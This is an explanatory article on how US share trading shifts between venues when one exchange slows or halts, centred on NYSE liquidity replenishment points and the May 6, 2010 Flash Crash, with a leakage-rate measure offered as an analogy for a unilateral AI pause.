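# Trading that moves to other venues when one exchange slows or halts, and what it implies for an AI pause by one company or country

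## How one share comes to trade in many places

Shares in a large American company trade in dozens of places, or venues, at once. The company lists its shares on one exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), but they also trade on other exchanges, on private trading systems, and through brokers that fill their customers' orders themselves. When one venue slows or stops, people who want to trade can wait for it, give up, or send their orders to another venue. This raises the question of whether a halt by one party stops an activity or moves it elsewhere.

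Stock markets are a good place to look for an answer because venues keep detailed records of orders and trades. The best-known case is May 6, 2010, which was investigated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered. Among other things, the staff wanted to know whether slowing trading on one venue while it continued as normal on another had made matters worse. The same question comes up in AI, where one company or country might pause while its rivals carry on.

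### Order books and liquidity

A venue that matches buyers with sellers keeps an order book, a list of waiting orders ranked by price. An order to buy is a bid and an order to sell is an offer. Here are two invented books for the same share, on venues A and B.

| Price | Venue A | Venue B |
|---|---|---|
| $20.05 | 400 offered | |
| $20.03 | | 500 offered |
| $20.02 | 200 offered | |
| $20.00 | 300 bid for | |
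| $19.99 | | 600 bid for |
| $19.98 | 500 bid for | |
| $19.97 | | 800 bid for |
| $19.90 | 1,000 bid for | |

On venue A alone, the best bid is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.02. The traders behind these orders have each named a price and are waiting for someone to accept it. A trader in a hurry can instead send a market order, which trades at once at whatever prices are in the book. If a market order to sell 1,000 shares arrives, it fills the bids for 300 shares at $20.00 and 500 at $19.98, then sells the last 200 at $19.90. The seller gets an average of $19.97 a share, and the best remaining bid is 10 cents lower than before.

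Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Venue A has enough for a sale of 300 shares, or even 800, but not much more. Liquidity can also disappear quickly. If the bidders at $20.00 and $19.98 cancel their orders just before the sale, all 1,000 shares sell at $19.90, although nothing about the company has changed.

### From one floor to many venues

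The exchange that lists a share has a special role, but other venues can trade the share too. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), Congress decided in 1975 that the United States should have a national market system of competing markets linked by technology. The NYSE still kept most of the trading in its listed shares for a long time. It handled about 79% of that trading in January 2005 and about 25% by October 2009.

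In between, the exchange had automated. Until October 2006 people on the NYSE's floor did most of the trading by hand, and in January 2005 a small order that could trade immediately took 10.1 seconds on average. By October 2009 it took 0.7 seconds. The SEC's 2005 rules withdrew legal protection from prices that only a person on the floor could fill, and the SEC considers those rules an important reason for the change.

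Trading in US-listed shares in September 2009 was divided roughly as it would be going into May 2010. Nasdaq executed 19.4% of the volume, the NYSE 14.7% and its sister exchange NYSE Arca 13.2%. Registered exchanges together had just under 64%. Electronic networks that displayed their prices publicly had about 11%, and about 32 "dark pools", private systems that do not publish their orders, had 8%. The remaining 17.5% traded inside more than 200 brokers and dealers. Small investors dealt mostly with this last group. Eight large retail brokers whose disclosures the SEC reviewed sent nearly all their customers' market orders to dealers that trade from their own stock of shares.

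Trading has since spread further. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) counts 17 exchanges, up from eight in 2005, and 33 alternative trading systems, the legal category that includes dark pools. In January 2026, 50.1% of share volume traded on exchanges and 49.9% off them. A large order has somewhat fewer places to go than the number of venues suggests, because ten of the 17 exchanges each had less than 1% of the dollar volume.

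One minus the sum of venues' squared market shares measures how widely trading is spread among the venues that display prices. This index is 0 when all trading happens on one venue and approaches 1 as trading spreads across many. For NYSE-listed stocks it was 0.176 in February 2005, 0.816 in February 2014 and 0.750 in January 2026. An NYSE halt in 2005 would have removed most of the public market for one of these stocks, whereas by 2010 it would have removed one of several venues of similar size.

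### What an order router does

No human trader could watch all these books, so brokers use an order router, software that decides which venue to send each order to. It reads prices from the venues, estimates where hidden orders may be waiting, and often splits one large order into many small ones. Brokers also owe their customers a duty of "best execution", meaning the most favorable terms reasonably available, and most of them use the router to try to meet it.

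With both invented order books open, a router selling 1,000 shares would sell 300 on A at $20.00, 600 on B at $19.99 and the last 100 on A at $19.98. The seller would get an average of $19.992 a share, about two cents more than on A alone. If A halts, the router sends the whole order to B, where 600 shares sell at $19.99 and 400 at $19.97, for an average of $19.982. The trade still happens, and the halt costs the seller one cent a share.

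The next seller is less lucky. Venue B has 400 shares of bids left and nobody behind them.

Orders can also move between exchanges quickly. The US exchanges keep their matching computers in three New Jersey data centers, in Mahwah, Carteret and Secaucus, and a message between them takes at most a few hundred microseconds. A broker connected to every exchange can switch without preparation, and the customer doesn't have to do anything or even know.

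### What the order protection rule requires

Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, the SEC's 2005 package of market rules, limits how freely orders can bypass an exchange. Known as the order protection rule, it requires every venue to have procedures that prevent trades at a price worse than the best automatically accessible quote on another exchange. If venue A bids $20.00 and venue B bids $19.99, B may not fill an incoming sell order at $19.99 while A's bid stands. B can match A's price, pass the order on to A, or send it back.

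The rule forbids trades at worse prices elsewhere, but as the SEC explains, it does not require anyone to send an order to the exchange with the best price. It also protects only the best bid and best offer on each exchange, so A's bid for 500 shares at $19.98 has no protection while its bid at $20.00 remains. In what traders call a sweep, a trader in a hurry may sell on B at prices down to $19.97, provided that another order goes to A at the same moment for the 300 shares at $20.00.

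The requirement that matters most for halts is that orders be filled automatically. A quote is protected only if the exchange's system immediately fills an incoming order against it, up to the full displayed size, and reports back at once. If a person has to act first, the quote is manual, and other venues may ignore it. An exchange must label its quotes as manual as soon as it has reason to think it can no longer fill orders automatically.

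Suppose venue A switches this share to manual trading. Its bid of $20.00 is still publicly displayed, and a patient seller might still get that price. But B is now allowed to trade at $19.99, and there is reason to route the order there. A certain $19.99 now can easily be worth more to a seller than a possible $20.00 in half a minute, especially when prices are falling. Before the 2005 reform, manual and automatic quotes had equal protection, so a fast electronic market could not ignore a better price on a slow floor. According to the SEC, nearly everyone who commented on the reform thought this arrangement was badly out of date.

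The SEC proposed abolishing the rule in June 2026, arguing that modern routers and the duty of best execution make it unnecessary. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) quotes the SEC's trading director as expecting a decision in the first quarter of 2027. Without the rule, an exchange that switched to manual trading would have no legal protection to lose, but brokers would still have to decide whether its prices were worth the wait.

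### Slowed, stopped alone, or halted everywhere

News reports tend to say that trading in a share "halted" for events that are quite different in their effect on other venues.

Sometimes an exchange slows trading in a share instead of halting it. The exchange keeps accepting orders and showing prices, but matches orders manually or through a timed procedure instead of instantly. In 2010 the NYSE did this at price limits called liquidity replenishment points. The share keeps trading at full speed on other venues, and the slowed exchange's quotes lose their protection.

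An exchange can also halt trading in one share, or in all shares, on its own, while other venues remain free to continue. Its computers may have failed, or it may have far more orders to sell than to buy and need time to find a price. Orders already in its book cannot trade there until it reopens, so their owners have to cancel them, if the system still lets them, before they can safely try elsewhere. An exchange that is partly working can cause more trouble than one that has stopped completely, because its quotes still appear on screens. The order protection rule has an exception for this, called self-help. When an exchange repeatedly fails to answer within one second, other venues may declare that they will disregard its quotes and stop routing orders to it, even if it never announced a halt.

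A regulatory halt requires every US venue to stop trading the share. The listing exchange can call one, for example when a company is about to publish important news, and other rules pause trading on every venue after very large price moves. Routers can't send orders to another US venue during such a halt, so any trading that still moves has to go to a related instrument, such as a futures contract or a fund that holds the share, or to a market outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

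### The leakage rate

Climate policy has a useful measure for all this. If one country taxes its steel plants' emissions, some steelmaking may shift to countries without the tax, and part of the emissions it cut reappears there. Economists call this leakage, and they express it as a fraction:

**leakage rate = increase in activity elsewhere ÷ reduction at the party that paused**

In an invented example, a trading venue stops for an hour and loses 100 trades, while the other venues gain 70. The leakage rate is 70 ÷ 100, or 0.7, and total trading falls by 30 trades.

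At a rate of 1, all the trading lost at the paused venue has moved elsewhere and the total is unchanged. At 0, none has moved, and the total falls by as much as trading at the paused venue. A negative rate means that trading elsewhere fell too, which could happen if traders on the other venues relied on the paused venue's prices and were unwilling to trade without them. If the paused venue lost 100 trades and the others lost 20, the rate would be −0.2 and the total would fall by 120. The rate can exceed 1 if news of the halt alarms people into trading more than they would have otherwise.

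The numbers in the fraction are hard to measure because both are changes relative to what would have happened without the halt, which nobody observes. Halts often come on hectic days, when trading rises everywhere. If 40 of the 70 extra trades would have taken place anyway, the true rate in the example is 0.3.

The answer also depends on the period counted. If 20 of the 30 missing trades take place on the stopped venue after it reopens, then over the whole day that venue has lost 80 trades and the others have gained 70. The rate is then 0.875, compared with 0.7 over the hour of the halt, and the total is down by only 10. The full-day rate is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether the halt prevented trades, and the one-hour rate to someone who wanted an hour of calm.

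The rate also counts trades regardless of their terms. If a sale moves away from a bid of $20.00, it counts as fully moved whether the new bid is $19.90 or one cent.

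## How the NYSE's slow mode released orders to other exchanges

The NYSE introduced liquidity replenishment points (LRPs) in March 2006, while it was moving trading from the floor to computers. An LRP was a price limit for an individual stock. When trading reached the limit, the NYSE could stop its computers from matching orders in that stock and leave the matching to a person on the floor.

### How the NYSE set the limits

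The exchange placed a share's limits a set amount, called the LRP value, above and below the last price at which it had traded there. In an example from the CFTC and SEC, a share that last traded at $20 and had an LRP value of 40 cents had limits of $20.40 and $19.60.

The LRP value depended on the share's price, its average daily volume on the NYSE and how much its price usually moved. It stayed the same throughout the day. The NYSE's *Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC*, in the version from which the exchange deleted LRPs in 2015, set these ranges:

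| Share price | Under 500,000 shares a day | 500,000 shares a day or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | $0.10 to $0.20 | $0.10 to $0.20 |
| $10 to $24.99 | $0.20 to $0.50 | $0.20 to $0.40 |
| $25 to $49.99 | $0.30 to $0.70 | $0.20 to $0.50 |
| $50 to $99.99 | $0.70 to $1.50 | $0.50 to $1.00 |
| $100 to $149.99 | $1.20 to $2.50 | $1.00 to $2.00 |
| $150 and over | $2.00 to $4.00 | $2.00 to $4.00 |

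The 40 cents in the agencies' example is the top of the range for an actively traded $20 share, or 2% of its price.

The NYSE recalculated the limits from the latest sale every 30 seconds, after each manual trade, and whenever automatic trading resumed. The limits therefore moved down with a gradually falling price, and only a sudden drop could reach them. A $20 share that lost 30 cents every half minute would have fallen to $17 after five minutes without ever reaching a limit 40 cents away, but a drop of 40 cents in ten seconds could have reached it.

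### What started the slow mode

An incoming order could trade automatically at prices up to and including the limit. Until July 2009, automatic trading then stopped, usually for five seconds and for no more than ten unless a manual trade was necessary. That month the NYSE began to narrow the conditions for stopping, stock by stock. Its proposal, published in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2009), gives several examples with a rising price. The equivalent examples for a falling price follow.

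Suppose the lower limit is $19.60 and buyers are bidding for 300 shares at exactly that price. An order arrives to sell 600 shares at $19.59 or better. The first 300 trade automatically at $19.60, and the outcome for the rest depends on the next bid:

- If someone is bidding for 200 shares at $19.59, another trade is possible, but it is past the limit. Automatic trading stops, and the market maker has to complete the trade by hand.
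- If the next bid is $19.50, the seller's minimum rules out a trade. The NYSE displays the remaining 300 shares as an offer at $19.59 and stays in automatic mode.
- If the next bid is only $19.15, it is also past the new limit, which is now $19.20, or 40 cents below the latest sale. The NYSE marks that bid as slow, while its offers can still trade automatically.

The NYSE slowed trading in a stock when its price moved too far. As the CFTC and SEC point out, this could happen even when the exchange's book held more orders just past the price limit. For example, a stock could trigger slow mode even if thousands of buyers were bidding one cent below the limit.

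### What changed in that second

In a falling market, the NYSE stopped automatically matching incoming sell orders with the bids in its book. It kept displaying a bid but marked it "non-firm" to show that traders could not trade against it immediately. The bid also no longer counted toward the national best bid, the highest price publicly bid on any exchange. If the NYSE had been bidding $19.59 and the next exchange $19.55, the national best bid became $19.55.

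The stock's designated market maker then took over. This was the one trading firm to which the NYSE had assigned special duties in that stock. The firm's trader on the floor could look for more buyers among the brokers there, or buy shares with the firm's own money. The trader then chose a price at which trading could restart, in effect running a small auction. The firm needed a floor official's approval before trading for itself at a price $1 or more from the last sale, or $2 or more if the last sale was at $20 or above.

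The slow mode ended when the market maker completed the outstanding trade or the order's owner canceled it. If a distant bid had triggered the slow mode, a new bid inside the limit could also end it. After the 2009 change there was no set waiting time. According to the CFTC and SEC, automatic trading often resumed within a fraction of a second, but in a volatile market it could take a minute or more. The NYSE was also developing software to do some of the market maker's manual work.

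Each restart set a new limit, which further selling could reach almost immediately. On a day of steep declines, a share could stay in slow mode for a long time or keep switching between slow and automatic trading.

### Where the next sell order went

The NYSE's slow bid was no longer protected, so a broker who received a sell order could either sell elsewhere at a lower price or send the order to the NYSE and wait. Whoever had programmed the order router made that choice.

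Sellers had several reasons to program their orders to leave the NYSE. A share's price had to fall by at least 1.3 cents a second to reach a limit 40 cents away before the NYSE reset the limit. At that pace, a seller who waited eight seconds for a price ten cents better would have gained nothing. Sellers also couldn't know how long they would have to wait, or at what price the market maker would restart trading.

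The displayed bid was also not entirely reliable. Under NYSE rules, if buyers canceled the entire best bid during a slow period, the exchange kept displaying a bid for one round lot, usually 100 shares, at the old price. A router could not determine from the price alone whether the original buyers were still there.

Finally, the NYSE's slow bid no longer counted toward the national best bid, so a broker who sold at $19.55 on another exchange got the official best price, even though the NYSE still showed a bid of $19.59.

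Before the SEC's 2005 reform, brokers did not have this choice, and trying for the better price on the floor could take 10 to 20 seconds.

### Selling 10,000 shares with and without the NYSE

An invented example shows what the choice could cost. A share has just traded at $19.60, its lower limit, and these bids remain on the NYSE and on two other exchanges, B and C:

| NYSE | Exchange B | Exchange C |
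|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at $19.59 | 1,000 at $19.55 | 1,000 at $19.50 |
| 3,000 at $19.58 | 1,000 at $19.40 | 1,000 at $19.30 |
| 2,000 at $19.57 | 1,000 at $19.15 | 1,000 at $19.00 |
| | 1,000 at $18.80 | 1,000 at $18.50 |
| | 1,000 at $18.30 | 1,000 at $17.50 |

A market order arrives to sell 10,000 shares. If the NYSE is trading automatically, the router sells 8,000 shares there, 1,000 on B at $19.55 and 1,000 on C at $19.50. If the NYSE is slow and the router bypasses it, the order has to go through every bid on B and C:

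| | NYSE reachable | NYSE slow and bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold on the NYSE | 8,000 | 0 |
| Shares sold on B and C | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Total received | $195,700 | $189,000 |
| Average price | $19.57 | $18.90 |
| Price of the last sale | $19.50 | $17.50 |

The seller loses 67 cents a share, or $6,700. The leakage rate is 1, because all 8,000 shares that the NYSE lost traded on B and C. The difference in the share price is much larger. The price falls 0.5% from $19.60 when the NYSE is reachable and 10.7% when it isn't, even though the NYSE still has bids for 8,000 shares within three cents of the last sale.

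A patient seller could do better by selling 2,000 shares at the best bids on B and C and holding the other 8,000 until the NYSE restarts. On B and C, those 8,000 would bring an average of only about $18.74 each, more than 4% below the last sale, so waiting is better as long as the NYSE restarts above $18.74.

But suppose the 10,000 shares belong to 100 customers with 100 shares each, whose orders arrive one after another. The first ten customers get $19.55. By leaving the NYSE, each gives up four cents a share, or $4, to avoid a wait of unknown length in a falling market. The next ten get $19.50. The price keeps falling until the last ten get $17.50, $2.09 below the bid still displayed on the NYSE. Each early seller made a reasonable decision, but together they used up the bids that later sellers needed.

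Some exchanges limited how far a market order could push the price. According to the CFTC and SEC, the BATS exchange canceled any part of a market order that would trade more than 50 cents or 5%, whichever was greater, below the national best bid when the order arrived. In the example, this rule would have stopped the single large order at about $18.57. It would not have stopped the 100 small orders, because the limit for each one was measured from a new, lower best bid.

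The example assumes that nobody places a new bid during the selling. On an ordinary day, traders would quickly buy a share that had dropped 10% for no apparent reason. The example doesn't show how many of them were still willing to buy on May 6.

### Time for buyers, if sellers wait

The slow mode was meant to give buyers time to respond to a sudden fall. If a large sell order lands in a thin book, the price can fall a long way before anyone can decide whether the share is now cheap. A pause lets floor brokers contact customers and gives investors time to check for news. The market maker can then match sellers with buyers who weren't in the book when the fall began. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008), the NYSE describes the aims as dampening volatility and giving participants time to react.

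This works only if the sellers are still there when the buyers arrive. That was a fair assumption while the NYSE handled most of the trading in its listed shares, but by 2010 it no longer did. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), published soon after the crash, argued that LRPs might work in a market concentrated on one exchange, but that in a fragmented market they had probably sped up the sell-off by sending orders elsewhere.

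Some orders could not wait even in principle. A stop-loss market order is a standing instruction to sell that becomes an ordinary market order once the share falls to a certain price. The customer may have chosen that price weeks earlier and be away from the screen when the share reaches it. Falling prices trigger these orders, so more of them tend to arrive just when an exchange is most likely to go slow.

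The NYSE's own filings suggest that buyers didn't always come either, although the mechanism was named for replenishing liquidity. In the SEC's 2009 notice, the exchange said that the pause did not often attract additional liquidity when all that remained was to display the rest of an order. This covers only the mildest cases, in which no trade was waiting and the pause lasted ten seconds or less. The exchange kept the slow mode for cases where a trade was still possible.

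An exchange that slows down alone risks losing business each time, which gave the NYSE another reason to use its slow mode less. In September 2008 it doubled the LRP values so that shares would reach their limits less often. According to the SEC notice, the exchange thought that triggering LRPs too frequently restrained trading too much and did not meet its customers' "competitive needs". Within a year, the 2009 change made the slow mode rarer still.

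### How the NYSE retired the mechanism

The NYSE kept using LRPs for almost three years after May 6, 2010, although people disagreed about whether they had helped or hurt that day. It stopped because of a new system of price bands that applied to all venues. When the SEC approved the bands in 2012, it said it expected exchanges to drop their own volatility mechanisms, since running both could make the market needlessly complex.

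The NYSE complied under protest. In a notice published by the SEC (2013), it called LRPs a key selling point with investors and listed companies, and complained that the SEC was forcing all markets "into a single mold". It would have preferred to run both systems during a trial period and compare the data. LRPs were generally narrower than the new bands, so they would have taken effect first. The exchange saw little problem with this because other markets could keep trading while its own quotes were unprotected, though critics had objected to that feature.

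The phase-out began on April 8, 2013, when the first group of shares got price bands, and ended on February 24, 2014, when the bands covered all the shares in the plan. After that, only rights and warrants, which let their holders buy shares at a set price, still had LRPs. In January 2015 the NYSE filed to remove those LRPs too, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2015). It proposed replacing them with a price collar similar to the one at BATS, which cancels any part of an order that would trade too far from the national best price.

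## What the diverted orders met on May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the NYSE's slow mode diverted sell orders to other exchanges just as many buyers there were leaving. Some shares in large companies sold for one cent. Most prices recovered within minutes, and the episode became known as the Flash Crash.

The preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC came out 12 days later and left most questions open, including whether the slow mode had made the crash worse. The two staffs answered that question in their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which they released on September 30, according to the CFTC's web page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

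### Slow trading spread before prices collapsed

May 6 began as an ordinary bad day for the stock market. Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and by 2 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 1.5%. In the morning, about as many stocks as usual reached their liquidity replenishment points (LRPs).

The number of securities going into slow mode started to rise above normal between 1:00 and 1:30. Between 2:00 and 2:30, more than 200 securities went into slow mode for longer than a second, and between 2:30 and 3:00 about 1,000 did. That was roughly 30% of all securities listed on the NYSE.

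The CFTC and SEC staff thought this increase might mean that the NYSE's order books were getting thinner, since a sale in a thin book is more likely to push the price to an LRP. The slow mode could therefore have been a result of the shortage of buyers, whether or not it also made the shortage worse.

### Buyers left as the market reached its low

At about 2:40 the whole market began to fall. The main share indexes lost more than 5% in five minutes, while traders also sold heavily in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. The indexes reached their lows between 2:45 and 2:47, soon after a five-second pause in the E-mini, and then started to recover.

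Many individual shares had their worst trades after that. Exchanges later canceled the day's most extreme trades. Only 91 of these took place between 2:40 and 2:45, when the indexes were falling fastest, compared with 11,446 between 2:45 and 2:50 and 4,703 between 2:50 and 2:55.

The final report attributes this second wave to a loss of buyers. Much of the buying and selling normally comes from firms whose computers continuously post bids and offers and earn a small profit on each trade. At about 2:45, many of these firms' programs paused because prices had moved so suddenly. Some firms kept trading but bid for fewer shares or at much lower prices, and others withdrew completely.

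This withdrawal was hard to see in the early data. For the preliminary report, each exchange provided figures for its ten largest liquidity providers. Together, these firms supplied more shares than they took throughout the hour, and even more after 2:40. But the figures covered only the number of shares, so buying 100 shares at $5 counted as much as buying 100 at $40. The totals could also hide firms that had stopped trading.

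Some traders also had reason to doubt the prices on their screens, because NYSE quotes in many shares were reaching the public data feed late. Procter & Gamble's shares fell by about ten cents a second on average, so a quote that was five seconds old could be wrong by 50 cents. Firms that also received prices directly from the NYSE could see two different prices for the same share, and some had programmed their systems to stop when that happened. The staffs concluded in the final report that data delays were not the primary cause of the crash, but that uncertainty about data had influenced what traders did.

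### Retail orders arrived on the exchanges

While buyers were leaving, the exchanges also received orders that don't normally reach them. Many of the dealers who usually fill small investors' market orders didn't want to buy in a falling market, so they sent the orders to the exchanges instead.

The CFTC and SEC counted trades on each venue in the 20 minutes before 2:40 and the 20 minutes after. The table shows the largest venues and how many trades each later canceled.

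| Venue | Trades, 2:20–2:40 | Trades, 2:40–3:00 | Share before | Share after | Canceled trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 667,368 | 1,039,233 | 11.7% | 14.6% | 0 |
| Nasdaq | 1,482,761 | 2,052,647 | 25.9% | 28.8% | 12,306 |
| NYSE Arca | 886,899 | 1,110,765 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 4,903 |
| BATS | 988,252 | 1,177,318 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 1,094 |
| Off exchanges | 1,287,489 | 1,101,252 | 22.5% | 15.4% | 1,816 |

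Total trading rose by about a quarter, but the number of trades off the exchanges fell by 14%. If dealers and dark pools had kept their earlier share, they would have handled about 1.6 million trades between 2:40 and 3:00, around 500,000 more than the 1.1 million they did handle. The figures don't separate dealers from dark pools, so they can't show exactly how many retail orders moved.

Nobody had halted off-exchange trading, but each dealer could stop buying, and the orders it no longer wanted then went to the public exchanges. Many of these orders came from stop-loss instructions that small investors had left with their brokers, and each sale could lower the price enough to trigger the next one.

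### How a share could sell for one cent

Market makers had to display both a bid and an offer at all times. A market maker that did not want to trade could meet this requirement by posting stub quotes, placeholder prices so far from the market that nobody was supposed to trade at them. It might bid one cent for a $40 share and offer to sell it at $100,000.

A stub quote normally does no harm, because the order book has plenty of better bids. If those bids run out, the stub quote becomes the best bid, and the next market order to sell trades at one cent.

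This happened to Accenture, a large consulting company listed on the NYSE. Its shares traded at $41.78 at 2 p.m. At 2:47:47 the best bid was still about $30, but seven seconds later it was one cent. Someone selling 100 shares would have received about $3,000 at the start of those seven seconds and $1 at the end. The price returned to its earlier level within seconds.

Accenture shares traded at one cent and at more than $30 within the same second. Sellers were still asking over $30, and buyers were willing to pay it. The one-cent trades happened because too few bids were waiting when the market orders to sell arrived, not because investors had decided the company was worthless.

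Once every automatic bid above one cent was gone, the order protection rule allowed a router to legally sell a customer's shares for one cent, even while a person on the NYSE's floor was looking for a buyer at $35.

The same thing happened to buyers of a few stocks. At 2:57:08 someone bought shares in the auction house Sotheby's at $99,999.9999 each, although the best offer was still reasonable. The CFTC and SEC staff inferred that the order had gone past the ordinary offers in the book to a stub quote.

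Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, fell less far but drew more attention because it is in the Dow. Its shares dropped from more than $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes and were back above $60 roughly a minute later. They only began to fall at 2:44, four minutes after the indexes, which doesn't fit early news reports suggesting that an unusually large trade in P&G had started the crash.

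Most shares did not collapse this way. About 86% of US-listed securities never fell more than 10% below their 2:40 price. IBM, which also traded on the NYSE, lost about 7%.

### Which sellers got their shares back

Exchanges can cancel trades that are clearly erroneous. After the crash, they agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from the security's last price at or before 2:40 p.m. They canceled 20,761 trades in 326 of the 7,878 securities that traded between 2:40 and 3:00. Of the canceled trades, 7,416 were at prices below five cents.

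The canceled trades involved only 5.6 million shares, a tiny part of the roughly 2 billion that changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00. The shares in the canceled trades would have been worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices. In the same 20 minutes, investors sold about 3.6 million shares at least 90% below their 2:40 prices and received $557,516 in total, or around 16 cents a share.

Exchanges typically cancel trades that are 10% to 20% off when an isolated error affects one or a few stocks. On May 6 the threshold was 60%, measured from the 2:40 price. An investor who sold Accenture for one cent got the shares back, but one who sold P&G at $39.37, 36% below its 2:40 price, did not and lost about $2,200 on 100 shares. Roughly 87,000 trades took place at prices between 10% and 60% below their 2:40 levels, and those sellers did not get their shares back either.

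Cancellation also created a risk for anyone who wanted to buy cheap shares during the crash. Suppose a firm bought a $40 share at $12 and sold it a minute later at $25. The purchase was 70% below the starting price and the sale was 37.5% below it, so the exchange would cancel only the purchase. The firm would then owe a share it no longer had and might have to buy one at $40. Nobody knew the cancellation threshold during the crash, so buyers had a good reason to stay out.

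Short sales, in which the seller doesn't own the shares, made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. This is surprising because a share priced at one cent can hardly fall further, so there is little to gain by betting against it. Some of these short sales may have been ordinary customers' sales that a dealer passed on by selling in its own name, which can make the dealer appear to be a short seller.

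### Did the slow mode make the crash worse?

Many people suspected that differences between the exchanges' rules had made the disruption worse. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said, in a remark quoted by Euromoney, that it was "exacerbated by disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges". The NYSE was the only exchange that used liquidity replenishment points (LRPs).

In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC staff described two views of the pauses. Critics argued that diverted orders had caused a net loss of liquidity, which could have pushed some NYSE-listed shares down further than the rest of the market. Defenders argued that the pauses had attracted more buyers, who absorbed some of the selling.

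The NYSE also defended its liquidity replenishment points (LRPs). According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, the exchange was still convinced they were beneficial when it retired them.

The defenders' best evidence is that the NYSE did not have to cancel any trades. The CFTC and SEC staff thought the slow mode was the likely reason. Sellers who waited for a market maker to set a price did not sell to a stub quote on the NYSE.

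This doesn't answer the critics, who were complaining about what happened to the sellers who left the NYSE. Exchanges and dealers canceled trades in 56 NYSE-listed securities, including Accenture, and all of those trades had taken place on other venues. The slow mode may have protected the traders who stayed while hurting those who left.

One way to test the critics' view is to compare NYSE-listed shares with shares that had no LRPs. The preliminary report's counts make this possible:

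| Main listing exchange | Securities traded | Securities with canceled trades | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 3,277 | 56 | 1.7% |
| Nasdaq | 2,946 | 42 | 1.4% |
| NYSE Arca | 1,088 | 225 | 20.7% |
| NYSE Amex | 567 | 3 | 0.5% |

Nasdaq-listed shares did not trade on the NYSE, so the NYSE's slow mode could not divert orders in them. They still had canceled trades almost as often as NYSE-listed shares. At Nasdaq's rate, about 47 NYSE-listed securities would have had canceled trades, instead of 56. Slow mode may have caused the difference of nine, but so could chance or differences between the companies.

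The comparison is rough. It counts only falls of 60% or more (and a few equally extreme rises), so it leaves out P&G. The companies on the two exchanges also differ in size and in who owns their shares. Size alone probably doesn't hide a large effect, because large companies had canceled trades too. Trades were canceled in 12 of the 500 large companies in the S&P 500 (2.4%) and 30 of the 2,000 smaller ones in the Russell 2000 (1.5%).

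Smaller falls don't support the critics' case much either. Four of the 30 Dow companies lost more than 10% from their 2:40 prices: P&G, 3M, Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. All four were listed on the NYSE, but so were 27 of the 30, so four Dow companies picked at random would all be NYSE-listed almost two times out of three.

More than 200 securities went slow between 2:00 and 2:30, but only 209 of the trades that exchanges later canceled, about 1%, took place before 2:40. Until then, orders that left the NYSE could still find reasonable bids elsewhere. The extreme prices came after 2:45, when automated traders had withdrawn and dealers were sending their customers' orders to the exchanges.

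Even then, an LRP seldom led to canceled trades. About 1,000 securities went slow for more than a second between 2:30 and 3:00, and at most 56 of them, or about 6%, had trades canceled.

Trading also did not move away from the NYSE as a whole. The number of trades there rose by 56% after 2:40, compared with 38% on Nasdaq and 19% on BATS. Part of the increase may have come from investors turning to NYSE-listed shares, so the exchange could still have lost business in those shares. The figures also don't show how many more trades the NYSE would have handled without the slow mode, which is needed to calculate a leakage rate.

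The staffs concluded in their final report that LRPs had not played a dominant role. These comparisons are consistent with that conclusion, but LRPs may still have played a smaller role. In a stock like Accenture, NYSE bids for even a few thousand shares could have kept some market orders from reaching the stub quotes, if the buyers did not cancel first.

To measure that smaller effect, a researcher would need to know, for each extreme trade, whether the NYSE was then in slow mode, how many bids it held and whether those bids would have stayed. Few academic studies in the first years after the crash looked at waiting orders. Most used records of completed trades, which show where a sale took place but not which bids the seller's router passed over.

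### Funds that had no slow mode

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) were hit hardest. These funds usually track an index, and their shares trade on an exchange. They made up 227 of the 326 securities with canceled trades, about 70%. More than a quarter of all ETFs had at least one trade canceled.

Almost all ETFs had their main listing on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that was separate from the NYSE and had no LRPs. The NYSE traded only the shares listed on it, so nearly 83% of the securities with canceled trades did not trade there, and its slow mode cannot have diverted orders in them.

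Vanguard's Total Stock Market ETF shows that a price could collapse without LRPs or even a falling market. The fund had followed the market down and was following it back up when its bids disappeared just before 2:55. At 2:55:32, about eight minutes after the index had passed its low, the fund's shares sold for 15 cents, down from $56.88 at 2 p.m.

The ETF figures rule out diverted orders as the cause of most extreme trades, but the slow mode could still have hurt ETFs indirectly. A market maker in a fund bases its bids on the prices of the shares the fund holds, and often sells some of those shares to limit its risk. If many NYSE quotes are slow or late, both steps become harder, and the market maker may stop bidding for the fund.

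The differences between venues in the first table suggest that the receiving exchange's order book and rules also mattered. Nasdaq canceled about 60 trades for every 10,000 it handled between 2:40 and 3:00, and BATS canceled about nine, though a few of the canceled trades fell outside those 20 minutes. One possible explanation, according to CFTC and SEC staff, is that BATS did not refresh stub quotes after they had traded. Its price collar for market orders may also have helped.

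A small exchange could be a particularly bad place to sell. The stock exchange run by CBOE, better known for options, handled 4,743 trades in those 20 minutes and canceled 138, or nearly 3%.

### When Nasdaq stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca

Another diversion began shortly before the crash. At 2:37 Nasdaq declared self-help against NYSE Arca, so it no longer had to respect Arca's quotes or forward orders there. A smaller exchange owned by Nasdaq did the same at 2:38.

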